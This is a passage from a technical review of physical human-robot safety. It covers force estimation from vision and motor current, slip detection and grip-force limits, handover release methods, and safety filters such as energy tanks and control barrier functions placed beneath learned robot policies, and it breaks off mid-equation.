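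The network also has some of the older method's limits. It needs an accurate conversion from motor current to torque, usually from the manufacturer, and may need retraining for each robot. The researchers ran it 100 times a second, so up to 10 ms can pass between estimates.

*Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates force from the shape of a soft gripper. The gripper's flexible fingers bend visibly under load, and a wrist camera records them. Software isolates the gripper in each image and extracts its edges, from which a network estimates the gripping force. The team trained the network on 47.5 minutes of recordings in which the gripper pressed on 19 differently shaped fixtures attached to a force sensor. Across three test recordings, the average error was 0.91 N, compared with 4.20 N for an estimate from the gripper's motor current.

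Chen and colleagues use this network only before training, to label demonstrations with forces. They then train a policy to propose actions together with the force each should involve. At every step, the policy generates 32 proposals and the robot executes the one whose force is closest to the task's target. Over 15 trials per task, this raised success from 0 to 73% in berry picking and from 47 to 87% in lifting an empty drinks can. But the forces are predictions rather than measurements, so no force feedback corrects them if the gripper closes on a finger instead of a berry.

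Running the visual estimator live would help with some pinches, but it estimates only the normal gripping force and needs a clear view of the gripper. It would not detect contact with the arm. At 30 images a second, it would produce a new estimate every 33 ms at best.

*FD-VLA* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language-action model that predicts a force signal from camera images and the robot's state alone. The researchers collected 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks on a UR5e arm with a built-in force sensor. During training, one part of the model encodes the measured force as a list of numbers, and another part learns to reproduce that list from the images and robot state. In operation, the policy receives the predicted list but no force measurement. The prediction has no physical unit, so a threshold in newtons can't be applied to it.

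FD-VLA succeeded in 61% of 90 trials of wiping a whiteboard, pressing an emergency button and inserting a plug. The smaller model it builds on succeeded in 23% without force input and 39% with the sensor's raw readings. Zhao and colleagues attribute FD-VLA's advantage over the model with raw readings to noise and drift in those readings. However, the predicted force can only contain information about the contact that is already in the images and robot state. The improvement therefore more likely comes from what the network learns about contact during training than from a better measurement of force.

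This limitation matters for safety, for example when the gripper is resting against someone's arm. Under the spring law, the force depends on how far the position target lies beyond the skin, which the camera images do not show. Two contacts that look the same and have the same robot state produce the same prediction, even if one force is 5 N and the other is 100 N.

*ForceLDM* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains a policy to anticipate contact forces, but the robot still uses a six-axis force/torque sensor during operation, so the method does not replace the sensor.

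### Helping with a task and protecting a person

The table compares how the developers of the three substitutes tested them.

| Test | *FACTR 2* | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the force estimate | 0.55 N·m per joint | 0.91 N | None given in physical units |
| Contact with people | Five minutes of pushing by hand | None | None |
| Unseen objects | None reported | A force gauge that was not used in training | None, only new backgrounds and lighting |
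| Rare, hard contacts | None reported | None reported | None reported |

This evidence does not justify relying on the force estimates to protect people. A policy can benefit from an estimate that is right most of the time, because the robot can try again if it drops a plug. A person's safety depends on the largest errors, which may occur in kinds of contact absent from training. The 442 test images from Chen and colleagues amount to about 15 seconds of video at 30 images a second. Even 30 successful trials in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

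Force estimates from images can also fail at the same time as the policy, because both often rely on the same cameras. If a sleeve blocks the view or glare hides a hand, the policy may move into the person and the estimate may miss the contact. Motor current and joint torque don't depend on the cameras, so they can still reveal a collision.

Of the three approaches, the one in *FACTR 2* is the most promising for safety, since it responds to the motors' actual effort and was tested with a person pushing on the arm. A developer could run it alongside a momentum observer and stop the robot when either one detects contact. This could catch more of the light pushes on a cheap arm, but with more false alarms. But both methods use the same current readings and encoders, so a fault in those could disable both.

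### What a touch-sensitive skin would add

A skin detects contact before the force has travelled through flexible links and joints, and gearbox friction, posture and payload weight hardly affect it. It can register a light touch near the base, or a finger in the elbow gap, long before the joint torque reaches its threshold. It can also distinguish several contacts at once, and if it measures pressure, the robot can check the pressure limit as well as the force limit. Haddadin and colleagues note that even a skin that detects only whether there is contact would help in calculating the contact force from joint torques, because it would supply the location.

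The same researchers nevertheless consider it more practical and reliable to detect collisions without extra tactile sensors. Experience with grippers suggests why. Chen and colleagues report that thin, flexible tactile sensors often need custom fabrication, wiring and calibration, while camera-based ones need built-in lighting. According to *FACTR 2*, the soft materials in some cheaper sensors are not designed for the larger forces that a robot's hand often meets. Covering a whole arm makes these problems worse. The skin has to bend or leave gaps at the joints, where fingers can get trapped, and the robot needs a way to detect when a patch stops working.

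A partial skin may be a better investment. On an arm with a working momentum observer, the skin is most useful over the gaps between links, near the base and on the inner surfaces of the gripper, where contact is hardest to detect from joint torques.

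## Detecting slip and choosing grip force

A gripper that cannot sense slip tends to hold things either too loosely or too tightly. A full cup can slide out of a loose grip and land in someone's lap. If the developer sets a high force to prevent this, the gripper closes just as hard on a finger or a wrist. Shang, Seo and colleagues (2025) note in *FORTE* that most robots with two-jaw grippers rely on vision alone and either open and close fully or move the jaws to a chosen width. A learned policy for such a gripper commands only the finger position, and the grip force follows from that.

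### How much grip an object needs

A held object starts to slip when the force along the contact surface exceeds what friction can resist:

$$F_t > \mu F_n$$

Here $F_t$ is the tangential force on one finger, $F_n$ the force with which that finger presses, and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction between the two surfaces. If two fingers share an object of mass $m$ equally and the arm accelerates upwards at $a$, each finger has to press with at least

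$$F_n = \frac{m\,(g + a)}{2\mu}$$

A 0.5 kg cup weighs 4.9 N, so each of two fingers carries 2.45 N. With $\mu = 0.4$, each finger must press with about 6.1 N, before adding any safety margin. The table shows how the required force changes, assuming that water halves the friction coefficient.

| Situation | $\mu$ | Grip force per finger (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cup, arm still | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Dry cup, arm accelerating upwards at 3 m/s² | 0.4 | 8.0 |
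| Dry cup after someone pours in 300 g of water | 0.4 | 9.8 |
| Wet cup, arm still | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| Wet cup, arm accelerating upwards at 3 m/s² | 0.2 | 16.0 |

Braking during a downward movement requires extra grip, just as accelerating upwards does. An arm that is lowering the dry cup at 0.5 m/s and stops within 1 cm decelerates at 12.5 m/s², which raises the required grip to 14 N. An emergency stop meant to protect someone from the arm can therefore cause the gripper to drop the cup on a person nearby.

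A robot that can't measure friction has to assume the worst case. For the cup, this means gripping with 16 N, which a hand can tolerate from a broad, padded finger. A wet 2 kg bottle needs 64 N under the same conditions. A gripper always set to that force would crush soft objects, and it could exceed the pressure limit for a hand if a finger had a narrow edge.

Preventing slip and limiting grip force conflict most when the robot is holding a person. Suppose a robot steadies someone by the wrist, with an assumed friction coefficient of 0.5 between pad and skin. If the person stumbles and pulls with 200 N, each side of the gripper has to press with 200 N to keep hold. The industrial clamping limit for the wrist is 160 N. A controller that tightens whenever it detects slip would therefore exceed the limit just as the person was falling or trying to pull free. The controller needs a maximum grip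 force, and it must let the wrist slide rather than exceed it. A handle on the robot avoids the problem, because the person then decides how hard to hold on.

### How quickly the gripper must respond

People solve the same problem with a reflex. Zhang and Deng report that people keep their grip force a fixed margin above the minimum needed to prevent slip, and tighten their grip about 74 milliseconds after a tiny slip.

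The weaker the grip, the further an object slides during a delay. With no grip, it falls 2.7 cm in 74 ms, 20 cm in 200 ms and 1.2 m in half a second. If the grip provides 90% of the friction needed to hold the object, it slides a tenth as far in the same time. Even then, a vision-language-action model that takes three quarters of a second to respond would let the object slide about 28 cm, which is more than the height of most cups. A faster program therefore has to handle the response to slip.

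Some sensors can detect a slip before the whole object moves. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes incipient slip as the stage when part of the contact surface is slipping while the rest still holds. Tightening the grip at this stage can prevent the object from sliding.

### Ways to sense slip

*Slip Detection Strategies for Automatic Grasping in Prosthetic Hands* (Kyberd, 2023) distinguishes two signs of slip: vibration as the surfaces slide, and changes in the normal and tangential forces on the fingers. Several recent projects detect slip from vibration. *SlipSense* (Jian, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a fingertip with an accelerometer and a pressure array. *SAFE* (Wang, Kamat and Bhansali, 2026) uses a flexible finger fitted with piezoelectric film, which produces an electric charge when it deforms. *A-SLIP* (Yoo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) puts contact microphones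 behind silicone pads. Shang and colleagues printed air channels into soft fingers and measured the pressure inside.

| Sensor | Frequency range or rate | Reaction time | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | 10 Hz to 4 kHz | Median of about 13 ms on new objects | 3.2% of readings; gripper movements can trigger it | No price given |
| Piezoelectric film with motor signals | 16 Hz to 24 kHz | Uses the last 500 ms of signal | 0.8% of windows without slip or breakage | About $84 |
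| Contact microphones | Audio, range not given | Uses the last 200 ms of signal | No rate given; motor noise affects some layouts | Low, no price given |
| Air channels | 10 to 50 Hz | Under 100 ms | None in 310 grasps | No price given |
| Camera-based fingertip | 20 to 60 images a second | At least 17 to 50 ms between images | Less reliable on smooth surfaces | $355 to $510 |
| Motor current alone | Depends on the motor | Uses the last 500 ms of signal | More errors than with the film | No added hardware |
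| Ordinary video | Typically 30 images a second | At least 33 ms between images | Depends on whether the fingers hide the object | No added hardware |

The reaction times are not directly comparable. Jian and colleagues measured the delay from the start of a slip, using a motorised test stand that pulled objects through the gripper and recorded their position to 0.02 mm. Wang and colleagues' system produces a new result 104 times a second, but each result covers half a second of signal, and they don't report the delay from the start of a slip to the alarm. Jian and colleagues note that few projects report this delay. Two that reported it had delays of 17 and 20 ms, but one used three objects and the other used a single object.

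Vibration sensors also pick up noise from the robot itself. In tests by Jian and colleagues, the aftershocks of gripper movements caused false slip detections when the accelerometer was used alone, and changes of grip caused them when the pressure array was used alone. Combining the two sensors reduced false positives on new objects to 1.6% of readings. At 240 readings a second, that is still an average of almost four false readings a second. They probably come in clusters, and a controller can wait for several positive readings in a row before reacting, which adds about 4 ms of delay per reading.

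Sensor placement also affects how accurately the robot estimates slip direction. With two microphones in the centre of the pads, the error in the estimated slip direction was almost twice as high when the robot's own movement caused the slip as when a person moved the object. With four microphones the error rose by only 13%. Yoo and colleagues also found that longer recordings improved detection, from 72.5% correct with 100 ms of sound to 88.5% with 300 ms, but a longer recording gives the object more time to fall.

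Good results on familiar objects may not carry over to new ones. *Understanding Spike Encoding across IoT Sensing Modalities* (2026) tested slip detection from touch data on objects left out of training. In the screwdriver test, one way of encoding the signal caught 67.5% of slips with a false-positive rate of 48%. Another reduced false positives to 38% but caught only 60.5% of slips, so neither would be usable in a gripper near people.

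Camera-based fingertips measure shear, the sideways stretching of the surface. A small camera inside the finger tracks markers on a soft gel, and software checks for markers that no longer move with the object. This can reveal incipient slip, and motor noise is unlikely to trigger it. But the gel may still be stretched from an earlier load, and *Modeling, Simulation, and Application of Spatio-Temporal Characteristics Detection in Incipient Slip* (2025) criticises methods that ignore this history. The gel also needs firm contact. Shang and colleagues cite a system that needed 50 N to detect a crayon box or a sponge slipping, which is far too much for a delicate object or a person's finger.

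Motor current costs nothing extra to measure but contains less information about slip. The detector by Wang and colleagues had an F1 score of 0.75 for slip with motor signals alone, compared with 0.92 when it also used the film. The F1 score combines the share of slips detected with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. An ordinary camera can show slip only once the object has visibly moved relative to the fingers, and the fingers often hide the contact.

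### Dropped and crushed objects

Two projects compared a grip that responds to slip with fixed settings.

| Experiment | Fixed light grip | Fixed strong grip | Grip that responds to slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues, 31 kinds of object | 52.6% success | 60% success | 91.9% success |
| Wang and colleagues, five kinds of object | 71.7% success | 60.9% success | 91.3% success |

Shang and colleagues ran 310 trials with slip detection. The gripper started at 0.25 N and tightened a little each time it detected slip during the lift. Without slip detection, it usually failed to lift cans, jars and fruit. When it closed as far as it could, it broke the surface of eight of the 14 fragile items and permanently deformed three more, including a blueberry. The gripper's fingers are soft, and rigid ones would probably have done more damage.

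The detector missed every slip in 20 trials with a hard-boiled egg and a smooth biscuit box, because both objects slid steadily instead of sticking and jerking. In another trial, it detected several slips of a crisps tube, but the gripper reacted too slowly to catch it. The gripper's motors accepted only 25 commands a second, although the slip detector ran at 500 Hz.

Wang and colleagues tested each grip setting in 46 trials. The strong grip broke all ten eggshells, and the light grip dropped the soap bottle every time. Their adaptive controller makes a small test lift, and if the object slips, it lowers the gripper and closes it again with 20% more current. It succeeded in 14 of 18 trials with a soap-coated glass beaker, which was not in the training data. One beaker took 13 test lifts. This is a sensible way to find the necessary grip over a table, but the robot must finish it before carrying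 anything over a person.

The same controller also listens for cracking, and loosens the grip slightly if it detects any while the robot is carrying an object. The detector misclassified 5.7% of normal time windows as breakage. A false alarm could loosen the grip on a hot drink, so a robot near people should move the object away from them or put it down before loosening its grip.

Jian and colleagues report the fastest result. Four people pulled ten unfamiliar objects out of a robot hand in different directions, in 100 trials. The hand detected every slip without a false alarm and kept hold of the object 95 times. In the other five trials, it had gripped a cable near the edge of the sensor and pushed it out while tightening. The force peaked about 50 ms after detection. In separate tests, the system detected 76% of slips within 23 ms. These times add up to about 73 ms, close to the human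 reflex. Most of the late detections occurred at the slowest speed, 2 mm/s. Jian and colleagues have not yet measured how well detection works while the arm is moving.

### Letting go when a person takes the object

A robot should usually tighten its grip when a cup starts to slip, but during a handover it should let go if the cup is sliding because someone is taking it. The direction of the slide could help to distinguish the two cases, and the four-microphone system by Yoo and colleagues estimates it to within 14 degrees on average. But direction alone is not enough, because a person can also pull an object downwards, the same way it would slip from a weak grip.

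A common handover method is to release the object when the pull on the wrist sensor exceeds a fixed force. The robot in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) let go at 3 N. It also opened its gripper after ten seconds without a strong enough pull, which would drop the object if nobody was holding it.

Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, compared simple thresholds with a method in which the robot moves the object slightly up and down. An accidental touch from below resists only downward motion, while a firm grasp resists both. The robot lets go once it reaches 99% confidence that the person can support half the object's weight and push back with 0.5 N in either direction. Twelve blindfolded people each received ten objects with each method. The person had a firm grasp at release in 97.5% of trials with the new method,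 67.5% with a 1 N threshold, and 65% with a rule based on how much of the weight the person had taken. With the 1 N threshold, the robot often dropped objects at the first touch. With the weight rule, it dropped light objects and sometimes failed to release heavy ones.

This method suits a robot without touch sensors in its fingers, since it needs only a wrist force/torque sensor and a camera that locates the person's hand. It has been shown to work only for rigid objects, and a strong sideways push can cause errors. Some participants also found it too slow.

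A learned policy can decide whether to release an object if it receives touch data. In *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on a humanoid that held a box with both hands. Ten people took part in 300 trials. The robot was supposed to release the box in half of the trials, and in the other half it was supposed to keep hold despite taps, brief pulls and pushes in the wrong direction.

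| Version | Correct release or hold | Median release delay | Peak pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch history and compliant arms | 93% | 1.70 s | 4.07 N |
| Compliant arms, no touch input | 54% | 2.35 s | 4.67 N |
| Touch history, stiff arms | 82% | 2.00 s | 4.74 N |

Without touch input, the policy kept hold of the box in only 10% of the trials in which the person grasped it but did not pull. The robot's arms yielded when someone touched the box, and the policy apparently responded to this movement as if it were a handover. The stiff version dropped the box in 4% of its trials, when people pulled it free before the hands had finished opening.

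The most useful input was about 0.9 seconds of touch history. In one trial, the robot correctly kept hold through two brief pulls that reached 3.8 N, as much as the final, genuine pull. A 3 N threshold would have released the box. But even the best version wrongly let go in 40% of trials with short, sharp pulls. Marra and colleagues tested only one kind of object, and mistakes with a box matter much less than mistakes with a knife or an open cup of coffee.

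### Squeezing without slipping

Vibration sensors respond to change, so a slow squeeze or a steady clamp produces little signal. The film amplifier used by Wang and colleagues blocks frequencies below about 16 Hz, which corresponds to a time constant of 10 ms. After a sudden squeeze, its output falls below 1% of the initial value within 50 ms, even if the force stays the same. If a gripper closes slowly on a finger, with the force rising by 20 N per second, the output never exceeds what a sudden force of 0.2 N would produce, even after five seconds, when the force has reached 100 N.

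A slip detector gives no signal when a trapped finger doesn't slide, so a controller could wrongly treat the trapped finger as a well-grasped object. *Non-Imaging Optical Tactile Sensors for Robotics* (2026) similarly distinguishes slip events, which can trigger a tighter grip, from the signal needed to regulate force during a hold, which must persist under constant load.

Shang and colleagues built air channels that provide such a signal. The channels measured grip forces of up to 8 N with an average error of about 0.2 N, but the study had too few data above 8 N, where the forces start to matter most for a trapped finger. The channels also react to temperature, so the warmth of a person's hand could distort the reading.

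A cheaper option is to estimate grip force from motor current, using soft fingers. *Nori A3* (2026) describes a low-cost robot whose rubbery fingers keep deforming after contact, so the current rises gradually as the grip tightens. With rigid fingers, the current jumps and is hard to distinguish from the effect of the motor's inertia. The robot converts the current into a number between 0 and 1 for each gripper, with 1 as the maximum grip. An engineer would have to calibrate this number against a force sensor before using it to set a limit in newtons.

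The robot cannot tell from any of these signals what is between its fingers, because a thumb and a rubber handle can produce the same current. If a person's hand can reach the gripper, the maximum grip force has to be safe for a thumb, even if the robot then cannot carry a wet 2 kg bottle.

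## Enforcing limits beneath the policy

Engineers cannot tell from a policy's parameters whether it will respect a force limit, and they may be unable to retrain a policy that another company built. They can instead enforce the limit between the policy and the motors, using a small program or the hardware. This layer works without any knowledge of the policy's internals. It passes on commands that respect the limit and changes those that don't. The table lists the options with the fewest requirements first.

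| Option | What it needs | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motors, light links, soft covers | Nothing during operation | Steady force and part of the impact | Enough strength for heavy tasks |
| Speed cap | Joint encoders | First peak of force | Steady pushing |
| Capped stiffness and target distance | Impedance control | Steady force | Impact |
| Energy limit | Joint speeds and torques, often a model of the arm | Energy the arm can deliver | Force, unless the stiffness at the contact is known |
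| Filter based on a control barrier function | Accurate model, fast control | Whatever the barrier describes | Whatever the barrier omits |

The options lower in the table can permit faster motion, but they depend on more things that can fail. Any option counts as a safety function only if its hardware and software are reliable enough, and standards grade that reliability by performance level.

### Caps on torque, speed and target distance

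A motor that cannot push hard protects people even if all the software controlling it fails, but gravity makes this protection weaker when the arm pushes down. Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 40 N·m and uses 15 N·m to hold up the arm. Half a metre from the joint's axis, the arm can push upwards with 50 N but downwards with 110 N, because its weight adds to the motor's torque.

A speed cap needs only joint encoders. It has to act on the measured speed as well as the commanded speed, because an arm pressing on an object can spring forward when the object gives way, even if the arm's target is stationary.

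To limit steady force, the controller can keep the target close to the hand. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a policy that sends ten targets a second to an impedance controller running 1,000 times a second. The controller clips the gap between hand and target to a maximum $\Delta$, which bounds the force at

$$F_{\max} = K\Delta + 2D\Delta f$$

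where $K$ is the stiffness, $D$ the damping and $f$ the controller's rate. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a gap of 1 cm, the stiffness term is 10 N. With a damping of 50 N·s/m, the damping term is 1,000 N, because the formula allows the gap to flip from one extreme to the other within a millisecond. A hand that meets an obstacle at 0.25 m/s would produce only about 12.5 N of damping force. The stiffness term is therefore the better guide to steady pushing, but the damping term shows why the controller should also smooth the target's motion.

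Clipping the target does not have to slow the robot in free space. In *SERL* (2024), which uses the same kind of controller, clipping limited the target when the hand pressed on a table but did not block a fast movement through the air. *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) combines several limits. Its policy shapes a field of virtual forces, which software turns into a target velocity with a fixed maximum. The software also keeps the target inside a permitted workspace and within a set distance of the hand, and the impedance controller has fixed stiffness and damping.

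The cap has to allow enough force to do the task and overcome friction. A joint with 13 N·m of friction, like the largest joints on the UR10e arm, would not move under a 10 N pull one metre from its axis unless the controller compensated for the friction.

If the policy also chooses the stiffness, the layer has to cap that too. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) places a shield beneath a vision-language-action model that proposes the mass, damping and stiffness the arm should imitate. The shield clips each value to a permitted range and enforces passivity, the condition that a controller does not generate energy. It also monitors a wrist force/torque sensor and, if the force is too high, softens the arm, backs it away or stops it. Of 1,000 adversarial proposals, none violated the passivity condition with the shield's correction, compared with 50.5% without it.

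However, passivity does not limit peak force, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. In 192 simulated trials of inserting a connector, the shielded model never violated passivity but exceeded a force or torque limit in about 5% of trials. This was the worst safety rate of the six controllers compared, although the model also completed the task most often, in 32% of trials.

### Energy tanks

Many controllers enforce passivity with an energy tank, a running account of the energy that the controller may still deliver. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) describes a version that multiplies each force command from the policy by a factor

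$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P_{\max}}{p},\ \frac{E}{p\,\Delta t}\right), \qquad p = |F^{\top}v|$$

Here $p$ is the power the command would deliver at the hand's current velocity $v$, $P_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed power, $E$ is the energy left in the tank, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a control step. The software then subtracts the energy spent in that step from $E$.

This rule does not limit a static push. Power is force times speed, so if the robot presses on someone and neither of them moves, the power is zero and the command passes at full strength.

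The starting level is also hard to choose. Under this formula every movement drains the tank, so a tank that starts low can empty before the task ends. One that starts high lasts longer but lets the robot release a dangerous amount of energy at once. In their review, Zanella and colleagues therefore warn against equating passivity with safety, and recommend limiting power as well as energy. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* takes its energy limit from the ISO collision model, which gives 0.13 joules for a trapped hand.

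### Deriving a safety filter

A safety filter changes a command as little as possible to keep the robot within a limit. Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the robot's state that is positive inside the limit and negative outside it. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, derive one for the kinetic energy of a whole arm. Their barrier is the energy that the arm may still gain:

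$$h = E_{\max} - E_{\text{kin}}, \qquad E_{\text{kin}} = \tfrac12\,\dot q^{\top} B\,\dot q$$

where $B$ is the inertia matrix and $\dot q$ the joint speeds. Kinetic energy changes at the rate at which power flows into the arm, and power is torque times joint speed. If nothing outside pushes on the arm, then

$$\dot h = -\dot q^{\top}(\tau - g)$$

where $\tau$ is the motor torque and $g$ the torque needed to balance gravity. The filter requires $\dot h \geq -\gamma h$, with a gain $\gamma$ that the engineer chooses. Substituting the expression for $\dot h$ gives a condition on the command:

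$$\dot q^{\top}(\tau - g) \;\leq\; \gamma\,(E_{\max} - E_{\text{kin}})$$

The power flowing into the arm may not exceed $\gamma$ times the barrier, which is the energy the arm can still gain before reaching its limit. The permitted power therefore shrinks as the arm approaches the limit and is zero at the limit. The barrier can fall no faster than an exponential decay, which never crosses zero, so an arm that starts within the limit stays within it.

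Many torques satisfy this condition. The filter picks the one closest to $\tau_{\text{cmd}}$, the torque that the motor controller computed from the policy's target:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau}\ \lVert \tau - \tau_{\text{cmd}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot q^{\top}(\tau - g) \leq \gamma h$$

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimization that a computer can solve within a millisecond at this size. Without torque limits, it also has an explicit solution. If the command would deliver $\Delta P$ more power than the condition permits, the filter returns

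$$\tau^{*} = \tau_{\text{cmd}} - \frac{\Delta P}{\lVert \dot q \rVert^2}\,\dot q$$

and otherwise it leaves the command alone. The correction acts against the motion of the joints, so it works as a brake and never adds energy, whatever the policy commands.

For example, suppose a 4 kg mass moves in a straight line, with a kinetic energy limit of 0.5 joules and a gain of 50 per second. At 0.4 m/s its kinetic energy is 0.32 joules, which is 0.18 joules below the limit, so the filter permits 9 watts of power. A commanded push of 40 N would deliver 16 watts, so the filter reduces it to 22.5 N. At 0.5 m/s the mass is at its limit, and the filter permits no forward push.

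Califano and colleagues tested the filter on a Franka arm by suddenly moving the arm's target 40 cm. The arm reached 2.3 joules without the filter, but the filter kept it to the 1-joule limit.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the equations describe the robot accurately. If a 4 kg arm is holding a 2 kg object that the model omits, the filter calculates an energy of 0.5 joules when the true value is 0.75. The filter also works only on robots that accept torque commands, and many arms accept only position commands.

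An outside push can take the arm over its energy limit. Califano and colleagues show that, under a steady push, the excess energy settles at the power of the push divided by the gain $\gamma$. Someone who pushes with 10 N along the direction of motion at 0.5 m/s adds 5 watts, so the excess is 0.1 joules with a gain of 50 and 1 joule with a gain of 5. A higher gain keeps the excess smaller but makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. When a person pushed the real arm by hand, its energy briefly exceeded the 0.3 joule limit even though the filter used an estimate of the outside torque.

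The motors also have to deliver the corrected torque in time. In another test, the researchers tied the hand down with a string and raised its target by 25 cm, which put 50 N of tension on the string and stored 6.25 joules in the controller's virtual spring. When they released the string without the filter on, the arm reached about 1.7 joules of kinetic energy. The filter removed most of the energy above the limit, but at the highest gain the arm still briefly exceeded it. The researchers attribute this to the motors' limited ability to follow torque commands.

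Finally, torque limits or conflicting barriers can leave no command that satisfies every condition, so the engineer needs a fallback. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, switch to maximum braking in such cases. Their solver also failed to find a solution within its 2 ms cycle in 0.0004% of cycles, which is about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time this happens, the robot repeats its previous command.

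### Limiting motion towards a person

A limit on total energy slows every movement, including those that take the arm away from a person. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, limit only the energy of the hand's approach along a chosen direction $d$:

$$E_d = \tfrac12\, m_d\,\max(v_d, 0)^2, \qquad h = E_{\max} - E_d$$

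Here $v_d$ is the hand's speed along $d$, and $m_d$ is the effective mass in that direction, given by Khatib's formula. When the hand retreats, $E_d$ is zero and the filter does not intervene. Otherwise the filter works as before, imposing one condition on the torques and making the smallest correction that satisfies it.

The researchers tested the filter on a Franka arm that reached for a target, with a limit of 0.05 joules.

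| Peak value | No filter | Total energy limited | Directional energy limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the hand (m/s) | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Energy towards the protected side (J) | 0.24 | Below 0.01 | About 0.05 |
| Total kinetic energy (J) | 1.88 | About 0.05 | 1.56 |

The peak speed was four times as high as with the total-energy filter, but that includes motion in every direction. A hand approaching at 0.56 m/s with only 0.05 joules would need an effective mass of 0.32 kg. At the energy peak of the unfiltered run, the hand carried 0.24 joules in the protected direction at no more than 0.61 m/s, so its effective mass was at least 1.3 kg. With that mass, the filter would permit an approach speed of only about 0.28 m/s, so much of the 0.56 m/s was probably sideways or vertical motion. Approach speed therefore rose less than fourfold, though it probably still more than doubled.

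The filter protects only the direction the engineer specifies. When the researchers protected a sideways direction instead, the arm reached 0.57 m/s, almost as fast as without a filter. In the main test, the arm carried up to 1.56 joules in total, about 30 times the limit, and a person outside the protected direction could have received part of that energy. The total-energy filter is the better choice when nobody can predict where contact will occur.

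In the only contact test, the arm pushed into a compliant object with a higher limit of 0.25 joules. With the filter, the peak force fell from about 13.4 to 10.3 N, but the steady force was about 9 N with or without it. The researchers ran only one trial for each condition and estimated the forces from the arm's joint torque sensors. They also set the contact direction in advance and used a conventional impedance controller instead of a learned policy. The filter should work beneath a learned policy too, since it receives only torques, but this experiment doesn't show how well the policy would then perform its task.

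### Converting an energy limit into a force

The low forces in the contact test would not carry over to a trapped hand. For a body part that cannot move away, the spring model gives a peak force of

$$F = \sqrt{2kE}$$

where $k$ is the stiffness at the contact.

| Energy (J) | Peak at 25 N/mm (N) | Peak at 75 N/mm (N) | Peak at 150 N/mm (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 87 | 122 |
| 0.25 | 112 | 194 | 274 |
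| 1 | 224 | 387 | 548 |

The last two columns match the ISO values for the hand and the skull. The 0.25 joules that produced about 10 N on the soft object could produce 194 N on a trapped hand, not counting the force from the motors. An engineer can convert an energy cap into a force cap only if the stiffness is known. Otherwise, the engineer has to assume the stiffest body part within reach and set a much lower limit for hard edges.

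*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) varies its limits accordingly, allowing 0.265 joules when a gripper meets a free hand, 0.014 joules when the hand is trapped, and 0.001 joules for a fork near a person's eye.

### Keeping the policy in familiar states

A small correction to the torque can still move the robot somewhere its policy never encountered in training. Römer and colleagues tested this with a Franka arm that sorted red blocks while a person took green ones from the same table. The arm completed the task in 43% of trials with a CBF filter that steered it away from the person, compared with 80% with a filter that slowed or stopped it along its planned path. The steering filter often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy could not recover.

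Their path-following filter converts each action chunk into a smooth trajectory. At every control step, it calculates where the person could be and where the arm will be during the next step and a complete stop afterwards. If both the step and the stop are safe, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check. The shield by Thumm and colleagues works on the same principle, and also uses these calculations to distinguish possible clamping from contact with a free body part. Slowing down does not give the policy unfamiliar input, because the policy receives only camera images and joint angles, not speeds.

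Across three tasks, the policies without a filter violated the safety constraints in 56% of time steps, and at least once in every trial. With the filter, there were no violations and the success rate stayed at about 80%. However, the method needs a reliable measurement of the person's position with a known maximum error, which a robot with one wrist camera cannot provide.

Other filters for vision-language-action models aim to avoid contact. *VLPSA* (2026) treats the action chunk as a path for a faster filter to follow, and keeps the whole arm and any object it holds away from obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) keeps only the robot's hand away from obstacles, and makes an emergency stop if no safe action exists. Neither limits the force once contact occurs.

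### Keeping a distance or yielding

Two controllers from June 2026 represent opposite approaches. Parma and colleagues use a barrier to maintain the separation distance that ISO 10218 requires when contact is not allowed:

$$h = d_{\min} - C$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the shortest distance that would occur if the robot began an emergency stop now, given the person's current speed and acceleration, and $C$ is a margin of 25 cm. In a simulation lasting just over four hours, a conventional monitor that could only slow or stop the robot on its path completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. The barrier controller, which could also deviate slightly from the path, completed 789 laps but missed 7% of the waypoints.

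In a test with a real UR10e, the barrier sometimes became negative when the person moved quickly towards the robot. At times the robot was still approaching the person because it could not reverse fast enough. A distance barrier does not limit the force if the person reaches the robot, so the robot also needs a contact limit.

Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, instead make the arm softer as its energy rises. They count both its kinetic energy and the energy in the controller's virtual springs. For a joint at an angle $e$ from its target, the stiffness is

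$$K = \frac{rK_0 + (1-r)\,E_{\lim}/n}{1 + (1-r)\,e^2}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{1 + (E/\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

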